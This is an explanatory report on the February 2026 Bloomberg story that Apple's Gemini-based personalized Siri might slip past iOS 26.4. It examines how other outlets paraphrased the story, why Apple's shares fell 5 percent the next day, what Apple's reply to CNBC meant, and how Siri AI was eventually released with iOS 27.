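# The February 2026 report that Apple's Gemini-based Siri was delayed, and what Apple released

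## What had Apple promised for Siri before February 2026?

In June 2024 Apple announced a more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, but nine months later it postponed the upgrade. On February 11, 2026, Bloomberg reported in *Apple's Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags* (2026) that trouble in testing could delay the new functions beyond iOS 26.4, the iPhone update due that March. Apple's shares fell 5 percent the next day, and Apple told the broadcaster CNBC that the new Siri was still on track for 2026. Neither iOS 26.4 nor iOS 26.5 included it. Apple (2026) released it with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026, under the name Siri AI and labeled "beta".

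Siri takes a spoken or typed request and either answers it or carries it out. Apple has shipped it on the iPhone since 2011, and it also runs on the iPad, the Mac, the Apple Watch and the Vision Pro headset. Some requests, such as setting a ten-minute timer, contain all the information Siri needs. The 2024 announcement was mostly about requests that require more information, such as a question about "Mom's flight", for which Siri has to identify Mom and find the flight details.

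### The three abilities

On June 10, 2024, at its annual developers conference, WWDC, Apple (2024) introduced Apple Intelligence, its brand for the generative AI features in its operating systems. Apple said these features would include three new abilities for Siri.

One promised ability was to use personal context, meaning the information in a user's own messages, emails, photos and files. Apple's example was "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended." The user doesn't name the podcast or say where Jamie mentioned it, so Siri has to search texts and emails for the recommendation, identify the episode and play it. For another of Apple's examples, "When is Mom's flight landing?", Siri has to find the flight in the user's data, then check it against live flight tracking to give an arrival time.

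Onscreen awareness is an assistant's ability to use what is on the screen. For example, when a friend texts a new address, the user might say, "Add this address to his contact card." The assistant needs the screen's contents to identify what "this" and "his" refer to.

The last ability was to act inside apps. Apple said Siri would be able to take hundreds of new actions in its own and other companies' apps, and gave the example "Send the photos from the barbecue on Saturday to Malia." Developers declare what their apps can do through a system called app intents, and Siri chooses from those actions. The barbecue request also depends on personal context, since Siri must work out which photos are from the barbecue before it can send them.

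Apple later called these abilities "a more personalized Siri". They were the part of its 2024 announcement that was delayed, while the rest arrived more or less on time. On October 28, 2024, Apple (2024) released iOS 18.1 with a redesigned Siri that accepted typed requests, understood users better when they stumbled over their words, and could answer thousands of questions about Apple's products. The assistant that Apple eventually released has all three of the delayed abilities, along with web answers and its own app. Apple's examples had hardly changed. When Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on June 8, 2026, it suggested asking Siri to find a restaurant that a friend had recommended in a message.

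### Version numbers and betas

Most of the dates in this story are given as version numbers of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Apple releases a new main version each September, and it numbered them in sequence up to iOS 18 in 2024. *Apple admits it's not ready to roll out Siri AI* (Liedtke, 2025) explains that in June 2025 Apple began naming each version after the following year, as carmakers do with their models. The version released in September 2025 was therefore iOS 26, not iOS 19, and iOS 27 followed in September 2026.

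Apple issues smaller iOS updates between its major September releases and numbers them in order after the point, so the 4 in iOS 26.4 does not mean April. Updates ending in .4 typically come out in March, according to iClarified's *Apple Sets New 2026 Target for Delayed Siri Features* (2025). Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that iOS 26.4 was due in March, iOS 26.5 in May and iOS 27 in September. A feature that missed the March update could therefore arrive two or six months late, depending on which later version Apple put it in.

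People outside Apple test each version before the general public gets it. Apple first gives app developers an unfinished version, called a developer beta, so that they can try new features and adapt their own software. A public beta for volunteers comes next, and then the general release. For iOS 27, these stages ran from June through July to the fall, according to MacRumors' *Apple Announces When iOS 27 and Revamped 'Siri AI' Will Be Released* (2026). A smaller update goes through them within weeks. The first developer beta is often the first chance outsiders have to check whether a working version of a feature exists, so reporters who cover Apple follow beta dates almost as closely as release dates.

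Apple also puts the word "beta" on features it has released to the general public. Apple Intelligence carried the label in its first autumn, and so did Siri AI in September 2026. Users did not have to join a test program to get Siri AI, but it worked only in English that month, with French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish to follow in October. Apple had announced in June that Siri AI would not initially come to iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and that it would not be available in China while the company worked through regulatory requirements there.

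### From "the next year" to 2026

In June 2024 Apple gave no date for the personalized Siri. It planned to release Apple Intelligence in U.S. English that fall, with some features, platforms and languages to follow "over the course of the next year", which taken literally meant by about June 2025. Internally, Apple expected to release the new Siri sooner. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* (2025) that "we thought by December, and if not, we figured by spring".

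In its October 2024 press release, Apple split the remaining features into two groups. Image tools and a link to the chatbot ChatGPT would arrive in December, while personal context, onscreen awareness and the new app actions would follow "in the months to come". Apple also promoted the new Siri in its marketing until early 2025, and that marketing later led to lawsuits.

Apple announced the delay on Friday, March 7, 2025, in a statement that spokeswoman Jacqueline Roy sent to John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball. TidBITS's *Apple Delays "More Personalized" Siri* (2025) reproduced the statement. Apple used most of it to list improvements it had already made to Siri, then said that the personalized features were "going to take us longer than we thought" and that it anticipated rolling them out "in the coming year". Apple gave the same sentence about the delay to the news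 site Axios, whose *Apple confirms delay for AI-enhanced Siri* (2025) counted the postponed features among the most compelling parts of Apple's AI plans. Apple offered no further explanation that day, but Federighi later attributed the delay to the design of the software.

Reuters took "in the coming year" to mean 2026. Gruber (2025) pointed out that the wording left room for a release before the end of 2025, though he would not have bet on one. 9to5Mac's *Apple confirms Siri's delayed features won't ship until 2026* (2025) raised the possibility that it meant the next twelve months, which would have set a deadline of March 2026.

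Apple did not at first clear this up at WWDC in June 2025. Federighi told the audience that the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar", and that Apple looked forward to "sharing more about it in the coming year". This was, if anything, a weaker commitment than the March statement, since Apple can share more about a product without releasing it.

Apple clarified the timing in an interview that week. Mark Spoonauer, the editor of Tom's Guide, asked Federighi and Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, whether he could say "2026" in place of a release date. Federighi responded by explaining what had gone wrong. Spoonauer asked again, and Joswiak replied, "Yeah, that's what we said, yeah." That rather offhand reply is the basis for Apple's public commitment to 2026. Joswiak spoke as though the March wording had meant 2026 all along, which few readers could have known. Federighi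 would not be more specific. He told Tom's Guide that Apple would announce a date when it was ready to "seed" the software, or hand out test versions.

From then on, Apple's executives kept saying that the new Siri would arrive in 2026. BGR's *Apple Doubles Down On A Smarter Siri Coming Next Year* reported that chief executive Tim Cook described "good progress" on the summer 2025 earnings call and said the release would come the next year. Cook told analysts nearly the same thing in October, according to the transcript in Snell's *This is Tim* (2025). On January 12, 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement that Google's Gemini models would underlie Apple's own models, and mentioned "a more personalized Siri coming this year" (Google, 2026). Cook repeated "coming this year" on January 29, according to live notes by MacRumors (2026).

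When the February report appeared, Apple had not missed any date it had given since the postponement. MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Beta Launches Without Apple Intelligence Siri Features* concluded that there had been no second delay, only disappointment over a rumored date, and that Apple had until December to keep its word. That is right about the 2026 promise, but less comforting to someone who bought an iPhone in late 2024 for the new Siri, because the original period of "the next year" had ended in June 2025.

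### The target inside Apple

The more precise date, iOS 26.4 in March 2026, came from Bloomberg. On June 12, 2025, the day that 9to5Mac wrote up Joswiak's answer, Bloomberg reported that Apple had set an internal target of spring 2026 and that the Siri team was aiming for iOS 26.4. It cited unnamed "people with knowledge of the matter", according to the text The Star carried as *Apple targets spring 2026 for release of delayed Siri AI upgrade* (2025). Deccan Chronicle's version, *Apple Targets March 2026 for Release of Delayed Siri AI Upgrade*, includes a detail that an outsider would be unlikely to guess, which is that Apple's internal schedule uses the letter E for the ".4" updates. Apple declined to confirm the target and repeated "in the coming year". Bloomberg also warned, according to iClarified, that the timeline could still shift.

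Its author was Mark Gurman, a Bloomberg reporter who covers Apple and writes a newsletter called Power On. Stuff, a technology magazine, calls him "well-connected". Much of what the public knew about Siri's schedule between 2025 and early 2026 came from his reporting. Other outlets mostly summarized it, so when several websites gave the March date, they were usually repeating him.

Gurman's reports were more reliable as accounts of what Apple was planning at the time than as predictions of when the new Siri would reach users. In *Bloomberg: Apple now targeting iOS 26.4 for long-delayed Siri AI upgrade* (2025), 9to5Mac listed the internal targets he had described up to then: fall 2024, early 2025, May 2025 and finally spring 2026. Apple missed all of them, and its plan changed so often that even accurate reports of it went out of date. Federighi's on-the-record recollection, December 2024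 or else spring 2025, is close to the early part of Gurman's list. Bloomberg had also reported serious problems with the Siri overhaul before Apple admitted to the delay in March 2025, as Axios noted at the time.

Gurman held to the iOS 26.4 date through the following months and gave a more detailed schedule in January 2026. He reported that Apple would show the personalized Siri in the second half of February, test it in the iOS 26.4 betas, and release it to everyone in March or possibly April. Apple might also hold an event for it, according to *Gurman Details Schedule for Siri's Transformation* (2026), a summary on the technology site Thurrott. A larger change would come later in the year with a separate chatbot-style Siri, code-named Campo (Thurrott spells it "Campos"). Apple would present the chatbot in June and release it with iOS 27 in September, about six months after the personalized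 Siri.

Some outlets repeated the reports with less caution. AppleInsider wrote that, according to Bloomberg, iOS 26.4 was now "confirmed" as the release with the new Siri, though Apple had confirmed only the year. In early February, 9to5Mac relayed the last part of the schedule from Gurman's newsletter, which said Apple expected to release the first developer beta of iOS 26.4 in the week of February 23. 9to5Mac told its readers that they were "very close" to trying the features themselves.

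## What exactly did Bloomberg report on February 11, 2026?

Soon after that newsletter, Gurman reported that the new features might miss iOS 26.4 altogether. Bloomberg published his article on the afternoon of Wednesday, February 11, New York time. Apple released iOS 26.3 the same day, so iOS 26.4 was next. The full text of the article is in The Star's *Apple’s latest attempt to launch the new Siri runs into snags* (2026).

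### The claims and their hedges

Gurman reported that Apple had planned to put the new abilities in iOS 26.4 in March, but was now "working to spread them out over future versions". He added that Apple was "possibly postponing at least some features" until "at least iOS 26.5" in May, and perhaps until iOS 27 in September.

Gurman's wording in that sentence allows for anything from no postponement ("possibly") to the postponement of every feature ("at least some"). Because "at least" precedes iOS 26.5, that version is the earliest in which a postponed feature might appear, not the expected one. The months are when Apple would release the updates, with or without the new Siri. An updated version of the article, Gurman's *Apple's latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags*, changes "at least some features" to "some features" and adds a paragraph on Apple's share price.

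Gurman also wrote that the situation remained "fluid" and that Apple's plans might change further. An Apple spokesperson declined to comment.

If Gurman was right, the change of plan was very recent. The March target was still in place in January, and in the weeks before the article Apple was still planning to unveil the new Siri in February. Executives had long insisted that features announced in June 2024 must not slip past spring 2026. Gurman attributed the change to testing that had "uncovered fresh problems", mainly requests that Siri mishandled or took too long to process. He added that Apple's strict stance on privacy might be one reason the personal-data features were taking longer.

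The outlook differed by feature. The earlier targets in the table below come from Gurman's previous reports, since Apple had publicly committed only to 2026. When he first reported the iOS 26.4 target in June 2025, he wrote that there was "confidence internally" that Apple could meet it (quoted in MacDailyNews, *Apple targets spring 2026 for long-delayed Siri AI upgrade*, 2025).

| Feature | Earlier target | Outlook reported on February 11 | Evidence |
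|---|---|---|---|
| Personal-data search | iOS 26.4, March 2026 | "Especially likely to slip"; iOS 26.5 at the earliest if it did | Unnamed sources; a "preview" toggle in internal versions of iOS 26.5; employees who found the feature unreliable |
| Advanced in-app commands | iOS 26.4, March 2026 | "Running behind", with no version given | Employees testing iOS 26.5, who described early support that did not always work |
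| Web search | iOS 26.4, though Apple had not announced the new tool | iOS 26.4 still possible | Test versions of both iOS 26.4 and iOS 26.5 included it |
| Custom image generation | None public; Apple was testing it in iOS 26.4 | iOS 26.4 still possible | Test versions of both updates included it; testers called it "finicky" |
| Campo, the chatbot-style Siri | iOS 27, with an unveiling in June and release in September 2026 | No change | Unnamed sources; Apple was testing it in a standalone Siri app |

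The advanced in-app commands Gurman described were requests that combine several steps, such as finding an image, editing it and sending it to a contact. He did not report that every kind of app control was late.

The web search tool would answer questions with a written summary and links to websites, much as the AI search engine Perplexity does. Image generation used the same engine as Image Playground, Apple's existing app for making pictures. Because Apple had tested both in iOS 26.4, Gurman thought some of the new Siri could still arrive in March.

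The table omits onscreen awareness because Gurman reported nothing specific about its progress and mentioned it only when describing what Apple had shown in 2024. However, MacRumors' *New Siri Runs Into Problems, Features Could Be Pushed to iOS 26.5* (2026) reported that, according to employees, the test version of iOS 26.5 included onscreen awareness along with the other promised abilities.

### How the hedges disappeared

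Other sites summarized the article within hours, and several made it sound more definite than it was. TechRadar's *Siri will officially become Apple’s biggest-ever embarrassment* (2026) said at least some of the features "will now ship with" iOS 26.5 and iOS 27. *New Siri not in iOS 26.4 after all?*, from the German technology site heise online, kept the word "fluid" but said some features "will only be introduced" with those two versions. Slashdot's *Siri's AI Overhaul Delayed Again* (2026) described the problems as "forcing the company to push several key features out" of the March update. BGR's *Some Advanced Siri Features May Be Delayed Until iOS 27* had a cautious headline, but further down it said some features were "slated to arrive" with iOS 27.

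MacRumors wrote firmly that the features "will be spread across several upcoming iOS releases", then more tentatively in the same article that Apple "could postpone some or all" of them. "Some or all" is a fair paraphrase of Gurman's "at least some", but he did not write that the features "will be spread".

9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly pushing back Gemini-powered Siri features beyond iOS 26.4* (2026) was more optimistic than Gurman's report. It quoted his sentence in full, including the mention of iOS 27, but then said that personal-data search and in-app control "should still arrive as part of an update to iOS 26". Nothing in Gurman's text supports that. Thurrott's *Apple’s Big Siri Update May Not Be Ready for iOS 26.4* stayed closer to the original and kept the "may" almost throughout.

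These differences mattered by May, because iOS 26.5 contained none of the new Siri. Anyone who had read that some features "will now ship with" that update had reason to expect them there, but Gurman's original wording had allowed for the possibility that none would be included.

### What the evidence could establish

Gurman attributed his account of the change of plan to "people familiar with the matter", who asked not to be named because the deliberations were private. He did not say how many there were or what jobs they held, though he credited some details to employees who were testing iOS 26.5. Such people can know what Apple plans at the time and how the software behaves when they use it, but not a release date that Apple has yet to settle.

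AppleInsider distrusted the sources, writing that anonymous tipsters tend to leak when they "have an axe to grind" and that readers had no idea how old the information was. Outsiders can't check the tipsters' motives. The criticism about age is only partly fair, because Gurman dated the most important development, an instruction to Apple's engineers, to "recent days", though he was vaguer about when testers had encountered some of the faults.

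The instruction was to test new Siri features on iOS 26.5. Gurman took it to imply that the features "may have been moved back by at least one release". That is a reasonable inference, but Apple could test a feature in a later version without having ruled out an earlier one. Web search and image generation were in test versions of both updates at once.

The timing made the instruction more significant, because Apple was due to give developers the first beta of iOS 26.4 within about two weeks. John Gruber argued, in a post quoted in the blog round-up *Gemini-Powered Siri Features Delayed* (2026), that features meant for iOS 26.4 should already have been "in pretty good shape" inside Apple. He also doubted that they would arrive in iOS 26.5, since it would come out close to the June developers conference, where Apple would turn to promoting iOS 27. By his reasoning, the move to iOS 26.5 strongly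 suggested that the features would miss March but gave little reason to expect them in May.

Internal versions of iOS 26.5 also contained a notice saying that the update added "some Siri enhancements". Someone at Apple had evidently prepared for that update to include at least part of the new Siri. But Gurman did not say which enhancements the notice covered, and Apple could easily delete it before releasing the update.

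The same internal versions had a settings toggle that let employees turn on a "preview" of Siri's ability to search personal data. Gurman thought this suggested that Apple was considering warning users that the feature was incomplete or might not work reliably at launch, as it does with beta versions of its operating systems. AppleInsider objected that Apple's internal teams have many additional toggles, and that a feature could launch as a beta without being late.

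The objection is right about the date. A preview switch shows that a working version of some kind existed and that Apple did not yet regard it as finished. Apple could have included the same switch whether it planned to release the feature in May or September, or only wanted to let staff turn it on and off easily. Gurman's guess about a warning held up better than any guess about timing, since Apple labeled Siri AI a "beta" when it came out in September.

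Readers can't count the instruction, the notice and the toggle as independent confirmation of what the unnamed people said, because they knew of all three only through Gurman, and he may have learned of them from the same few employees. These details do make his account more specific and so easier to prove wrong. An early check came the following week, when Apple released the first beta of iOS 26.4 and MacRumors found no new Siri features in it.

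AppleInsider questioned the staggered rollout. It argued that personal data and app intents make up the entire back end of the new Siri, so holding them back "would seemingly delay everything". The site saw this as a reason to be skeptical of the report, since Bloomberg had so recently described a launch as imminent. Apple eventually released the promised abilities together in iOS 27, which was closer to AppleInsider's argument than to the staggered schedule.

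### Two Siri projects in one article

Most of Gurman's article was about the personalized Siri that Apple had announced in 2024. Near the end he turned to Campo, which he had described in a report three weeks earlier. Daring Fireball's *Gurman Scoops ‘Campos’, Apple’s Codename for a Chatbot-Based Siri* (2026) quotes that earlier report at length.

The personalized Siri would keep the existing interface but handle more kinds of requests. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly replacing Siri interface with actual chatbot experience for iOS 27*, Campo would replace that interface with a chatbot that people could speak or type to. The separate Siri app that Apple was testing would also let users manage their earlier conversations. Gruber welcomed this because he found it maddening that he could never return to a previous exchange with Siri.

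Apple also intended to build Campo more deeply into its operating systems. Gurman wrote that Campo would control features across them and find personal data such as files, and that Apple planned to use the new Siri engine in Mail, Calendar and Safari. Campo therefore overlapped considerably with the personalized Siri.

The two projects were to run on different models and servers. In January, Gurman had reported that the personalized Siri would use a custom Google model on Apple's own servers. Campo would use a more powerful version, comparable to Google's Gemini 3, and the companies were still discussing whether Google would host it. In February he wrote that Campo "will be powered by Google servers" and did not mention further discussion.

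A chatbot was a change of direction for Apple. Federighi had said in his June 2025 interview with Tom's Guide that the company didn't want to send people "off into some chat experience" to get things done. Gruber called the new plan a "180° turn" and thought it was inevitable.

Some coverage conflated the two projects. Engadget's *Apple's Siri relaunch is reportedly behind schedule* described the problems with the personalized Siri, then said the revamped assistant was expected to behave like a chatbot when it became available, so a reader could easily have concluded that the chatbot was late. Gurman had reported no change to Campo's schedule, although 9to5Mac's *Apple says it is still on track to launch new Siri* speculated the next day that if the "more primitive stuff" was behind, the iOS 27 work might slip too.

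### The argument over leaks

Part of the reaction concerned whether Apple had missed a deadline at all. In *Apple Cannot Be Sirious* (2026), M.G. Siegler, a technology writer who used to report Apple scoops himself, argued that Apple's bigger problem was that it could not fix Siri, and its other problem was that it could not stop leaks of its plans. Officially, Apple had promised the new Siri only for sometime in 2026, and it was still February. But Gurman's reports had led "the entire market" to expect it in iOS 26.4, down to the week in which the first beta would appear. Siegler wrote that without those reports, hardly anyone outside Apple would have known that anything was wrong.

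Matthew Cassinelli, who writes about automation on Apple devices, wrote in *CNBC: New Siri is “still on track to launch 2026”* that the rumors about iOS 26.4 "became accepted as fact – even to me, to be honest".

AppleInsider went further and objected to the word "delay". Apple had never announced a March release, and the site considered it normal in software development for some features not to ship when a company expects.

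Matt Birchler, another blogger, dismissed this. In a post reproduced in *Gemini-Powered Siri Features Delayed*, he pointed out that Apple had advertised these features as coming in 2024. He also wrote that companies plan and delay internal products "all the time", whether or not they have given customers a date.

Birchler is right to call this a delay. If Apple had been aiming for March and then found that it could not make it, the project was late by Apple's own schedule. The critics are right that an internal target is not a promise to customers, but Gurman had presented iOS 26.4 as a target from the start. Other sites, including AppleInsider, had made it sound settled.

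## Why did Apple's shares fall 5 percent, and what did Apple's reply to CNBC mean?

Investors reacted only mildly to Gurman's report on the day it came out. Apple's shares had risen as much as 2.4 percent that Wednesday, but by 2:52 pm New York time the gain had shrunk to 1.1 percent, with the shares at $276.71, according to Gurman. Bloomberg timestamped an updated version of the article 2:53 pm, about an hour before the market closed. The shares closed at $275.50, still higher than the day before. The 5 percent fall came on Thursday, February 12, when investors had several other reasons to sell.

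### Two days of trading

In the first reaction to the report on Wednesday, Apple's shares were down 1.2 percent, while the Nasdaq, a share index weighted toward technology companies, was down 0.3 percent. Gairola (2026), in *Gene Munster Says Apple Stock Sliding After New Siri Delay*, attributed these figures to Gene Munster, managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management. Munster took the small drop as a sign of "how low of a bar" investors had set for Apple Intelligence. He argued that the shares would have fallen further if investors had expected much from the new Siri.

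At 5:07 pm, after the market had closed, Bloomberg Law's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Questioned by FTC Chair Over News Curation* (2026) reported more bad news for Apple. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces U.S. consumer protection law, had written to Cook about Apple News, Apple's app for reading articles from many publishers. Ferguson was concerned by allegations that the app promoted left-wing outlets and suppressed conservative ones without users' knowledge. He asked Cook to check that the selection of articles matched Apple's terms of service and, if it did not, to "take corrective action swiftly".

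Ferguson did not accuse Apple outright of breaking the law. According to the FTC, he wrote that favoring or suppressing articles for their politics "may violate" the FTC Act under any of three conditions:

- The practice is inconsistent with the company's terms of service.
- It goes against what customers reasonably expect, so that failing to disclose it is a material omission.
- It causes them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh.

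The agency's notice mentions no fine or lawsuit. TechSpot left out the conditions and wrote that, according to the agency, the alleged bias "violates federal consumer protection laws".

Neither the Siri report nor the letter had much visible effect on the price overnight. Gairola gives an after-hours price of $275.90, slightly above Wednesday's close, and the shares opened on Thursday at $275.59, according to Stock Alarm, a market-data site. They fell that morning and were already down 5 percent when Benzinga's *Cisco Triggers Tech Selloff, VIX Spikes 16%* (2026) came out in the early afternoon. They closed at $261.73.

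Outlets differ slightly on Thursday's closing price. Stock Alarm and StatMuse both show a fall from $275.50 to $261.73, and Munene gives the same Thursday close in *Apple (AAPL) Stock Falls on New Timeline for Siri 2.0*. Parameter lists $261.82, nine cents higher. Either way, the fall rounds to 5.0 percent. Malik (2026) noted in *Apple Stock Posts Worst Day In 10 Months On AI Setback* that it was Apple's steepest one-day fall since early April 2025, when new U.S. tariffs had set off a wider sell-off.

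### How much of the fall was Apple's own?

Technology shares generally did badly that Thursday. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) described investors selling shares in companies that AI might hurt. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, fell 12.3 percent after indicating that its profit margin might shrink. Analysts thought the cause could be the rising price of computer memory, which AI companies were buying in huge quantities.

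The memory shortage was a problem for Apple too, since every iPhone and Mac contains memory chips. Lenovo had warned that the shortage could reduce PC shipments, and Benzinga reported that Dell's shares were down 10 percent by midday. Wallstreetcn's *AI panic spreads, tech stocks drag down US stocks again* (2026) listed memory costs as a further pressure on Apple, after the Siri report and the FTC letter.

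Subtracting the market's fall from Apple's gives a rough estimate of how much of the drop was specific to Apple. Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing, lists 14,681,140,000 shares as of January 16, so the full drop of $13.77 a share erased about $202 billion in market value. Wallstreetcn reported the same total and ranked it as Apple's second-largest one-day loss of market value. The ranking partly reflects the company's size, because Apple was worth about $4 trillion on Wednesday, so each 1 percent fall cost shareholders about $40 billion.

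How much of the 5 percent fall was specific to Apple depends on which index's decline is subtracted from it. The index figures below come from Reuters' *US stocks fall as tech slides and treasury yields drop* (2026).

| Compared with | Its fall on February 12 | Apple's additional fall | Value of the additional fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, an index of large U.S. companies | 1.57% | 3.4 percentage points | About $139 billion |
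| Nasdaq Composite | 2.03% | 3.0 percentage points | About $120 billion |
| Technology sector of the S&P 500 | 2.7% | 2.3 percentage points | About $93 billion |

So roughly half to two-thirds of Apple's loss was in excess of the market's. This is only an estimate, and it is slightly too low because Apple is one of the largest companies in all three groups, so its own fall pulled down the figures it is being compared with.

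A more serious weakness is the assumption that Apple would have moved with the market if it had no news of its own, which it had not been doing. Wallstreetcn's *"Hardware Defense" hedges AI anxiety* (2026), citing Bloomberg data, reported that the 40-day correlation between Apple and the Nasdaq 100 had sunk to 0.21 that week, the lowest since 2006. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always moved in step, and at 0.21 the index is a poor guide to what Apple will do on a given day. Apple also beat the index by at least three percentage points on three of February's first eleven trading days. A gap of that size in the other direction was not so rare that it must have had a single dramatic cause.

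The loss that remains after the subtraction can't be divided between Siri and the letter. That would require a period of trading when investors knew about only one of them, and Thursday had none because both stories were out before the market opened. In the last part of Wednesday's session, investors knew only about Siri, and Munster's figures imply an additional fall of about 0.9 percentage points during that time. But that drop came before Thursday's 5 percent fall, so subtracting it from Thursday's loss wouldn't give the letter's share.

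Neither explanation easily accounts for the flat opening on Thursday. If traders had thought either story would reduce Apple's value by $100 billion, they had all evening to mark the shares down, but they did not. Perhaps many investors heard about the stories late, or looked for something to sell once the market began to slide and chose a company with bad news. The prices are consistent with those possibilities, but also with memory costs causing much of the fall that morning.

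Journalists were often more confident about the cause. TechSpot called the letter the "latest catalyst" for the sell-off. Molla, in *Apple doesn’t have an AI spending problem*, dismissed the letter and argued that the problem was Siri. She reasoned that investors were worried about companies spending too much on AI, but Apple was spending comparatively little, so its larger fall needed another explanation. She blamed Apple's repeated failure to deliver its AI features. She also cited an estimate by the bank JPMorgan that small investors had sold $539 million more of Apple's shares than they had bought so far that year.

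Molla is right that fear of overspending explains little of Apple's loss. But she does not consider memory prices, which hurt hardware companies whether or not they were spending heavily on AI. The JPMorgan figure also covers several weeks, and it is small compared with the 81 million Apple shares, worth more than $21 billion, traded on February 12 alone.

The Siri report probably contributed to the fall. It was the more obvious threat to Apple's business, and it had already lowered the share price slightly on Wednesday. But headlines that attributed the whole 5 percent to the delay went well beyond the evidence. Munster's reasoning shows how unreliable these explanations are. He had read Wednesday's small drop as proof of low expectations for Siri, and by the same logic a much larger drop a day later would prove that expectations were high.

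Some small investors thought neither story mattered. Malik quoted a user of the trading forum Stocktwits who called Siri a "non-issue", the letter "even more of a non-issue", and the drop "ludicrous". The user was betting on a new 52-week high within two weeks, but the shares did not reach one in that time.

### What Apple told CNBC

Apple declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the delay on Wednesday, but it responded to CNBC on Thursday as its shares were falling. Jennifer Elias reported the response in her story *Apple's stock has worst day since April*: "Apple told CNBC it is still on track to launch in 2026." Cassinelli's *CNBC* post quotes that sentence.

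Her colleague Steve Kovach gave a slightly different version on air. He told viewers that Apple said the update would arrive "as promised" by the end of the year, according to the transcript in iDrop News' *Siri’s Massive AI Overhaul is Still Coming This Year, Apple Insists*.

Both sentences are the journalists' paraphrases, but Cult of Mac put "still on track to launch in 2026" in quotation marks and attributed it to Apple, which makes CNBC's phrasing look like Apple's own. The difference matters a little, because Kovach's "as promised" came straight after a remark about the features Apple had announced in 2024, which suggests that all of them would arrive. Elias wrote only that the new Siri would launch, which could mean a beta, a release in one language, or a first batch of features.

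Neither version contradicts Gurman. He had reported that Apple might move features from March to May or September, and all three months are in 2026. Any release by December 31 would keep Apple's promise, so the company could be behind its internal schedule and still be "on track". To deny the report, Apple would have had to tell CNBC that the features were still coming in iOS 26.4 or that testing had gone well, and neither journalist reported that it said either.

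The reply did not confirm the report either. 9to5Mac noted that Apple had not said whether the work was behind schedule. Apple had never publicly acknowledged a March target, so it could avoid the subject without changing its position.

Apple's reply made a delay into 2027 less likely, because Apple knew how its own tests were going and still repeated the 2026 date. iDrop News thought this would reassure anyone who feared that the new Siri had slipped to iOS 27.4, the update that would be due in spring 2027. But Cook had said much the same two weeks earlier, before Gurman reported the testing problems, and the reply didn't tell investors when in 2026 to expect the software.

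Kovach described Gurman's report less carefully than Apple's reply. He told viewers that, according to Bloomberg, the update was "not going to come out until May", but Gurman had reported that it might be postponed until at least May. Viewers who relied on the broadcast would have heard a firm new date from Bloomberg and a firm promise from Apple, and might well have thought the two conflicted.

News sites mostly understood that they were not, but they drew different conclusions:

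- 9to5Mac read the reply as a reaffirmation of what Apple had already promised several times.
- MacRumors' *Apple Confirms Revamped Siri is Still Coming in 2026* (2026) concluded that there was "no actual delay yet", since Apple had never publicly named a date within the year.
- iDrop News wrote that Apple's comments "aren't refuting the report entirely", which implies a partial rebuttal, though its article goes on to explain why there was no contradiction.
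- heise online's *Apple comments on renewed Siri delay* warned that Apple was "keeping the door open" to another postponement.

9to5Mac's reading is the most exact. heise online's point follows from it, because Apple can move the release within the year without breaking a promise that covers the whole year.

Some readers thought the episode discredited Gurman. The top comment under 9to5Mac's article accused him of pushing back his timeline once he realized he was wrong. The commenter thought it had always made more sense for Apple to announce the new Siri at its developers conference in June and release it in September. Apple did announce it at that conference, but this does not show that it had never planned a March release.

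MacRumors also stated as fact that Apple gave CNBC the statement because its shares had dropped. 9to5Mac more cautiously wrote "seemingly in response". The timing supports that explanation, and so does Apple's silence on the other story. Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press report that Apple did not immediately reply on Thursday to a request for comment about the FTC letter. Apple may have judged that Siri was what investors cared about, or it may have found the letter harder to answer.

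If Apple hoped to lift the share price, its reply did little. Kovach said the Bloomberg report had come out "yesterday, around this time", so his broadcast was in the middle of the afternoon, after most of the fall. The shares finished the day only $1.55 above their low. On Friday they fell another 2.3 percent to close at $255.78.

### The following months

Apple's shares rose 3.2 percent on Tuesday, February 17, the next trading day, while the Nasdaq 100 slipped 0.1 percent. Investors were again treating Apple as a refuge from worries about AI, according to Wallstreetcn. "People cannot use AI to create a new iPhone for themselves," one market analyst told it.

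The first beta of iOS 26.4 also came out that week, without the new Siri. Although this supported the most important part of Gurman's report, Apple's shares rose 3.4 percent over the week. Investors may have already priced in the delay, or they may never have cared about it as much as the headlines of February 12 suggested.

By February 25 the shares had reached $274.23, almost back to their price before the fall. They then dropped to $246.63 on March 30, well below their February low, and rose to $270.23 by April 17.

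Expectations were much higher by the time Apple announced Siri AI on June 8. The shares had risen 15 percent in May and closed at $307.40 on the Friday before the event, according to PhoneArena. Fortune (2026) reported that Munster called the event the most important WWDC ever, and that the bank Morgan Stanley thought it could recast Apple as an "AI winner".

The shares rose at the open that Monday and were up as much as 2.5 percent during the presentation. They closed 1.9 percent lower at $301.54, according to a report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. This time a broader market decline did not explain the fall, since IBTimes UK's *Apple Stock Plummets as Insider Warns Siri AI Delay* reported that chip and AI shares had broadly rebounded that day.

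Analysts and journalists gave several explanations for the drop. Semafor pointed out that many of the features resembled ones Apple had already unveiled and then delayed, that Siri AI would come out only as a beta in the fall, and that regulation could delay it in China and the European Union. Stocktwits' *Apple WWDC 2026* reported that Munster blamed the lack of a definite launch date. In the report that Euronext carried, Craig Moffett, an analyst at MoffettNathanson, said the updates were not "earth-shaking" but should make Siri "a credible chatbot". The shares had risen 15 percent in a month, so their price may also have already reflected expectations of a good announcement.

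In late June, Apple's shares fell 6.1 percent in a day, more than on February 12. E*TRADE (2026) linked the June drop to the soaring cost of memory, which makes it harder to dismiss memory costs as a cause of the February drop.

In July, Apple released the public beta of iOS 27, which let ordinary users try Siri AI. The next day, Apple's shares rose 4.01 percent to a record close of $327.50, while the Nasdaq gained 0.5 percent, according to Webull's *Gene Munster Says New Siri AI Makes It Feel*. Munster credited the new Siri for the rise. This is better evidence that investors cared about the assistant than the February prices are, because the rise came right after people outside Apple could test a working version.

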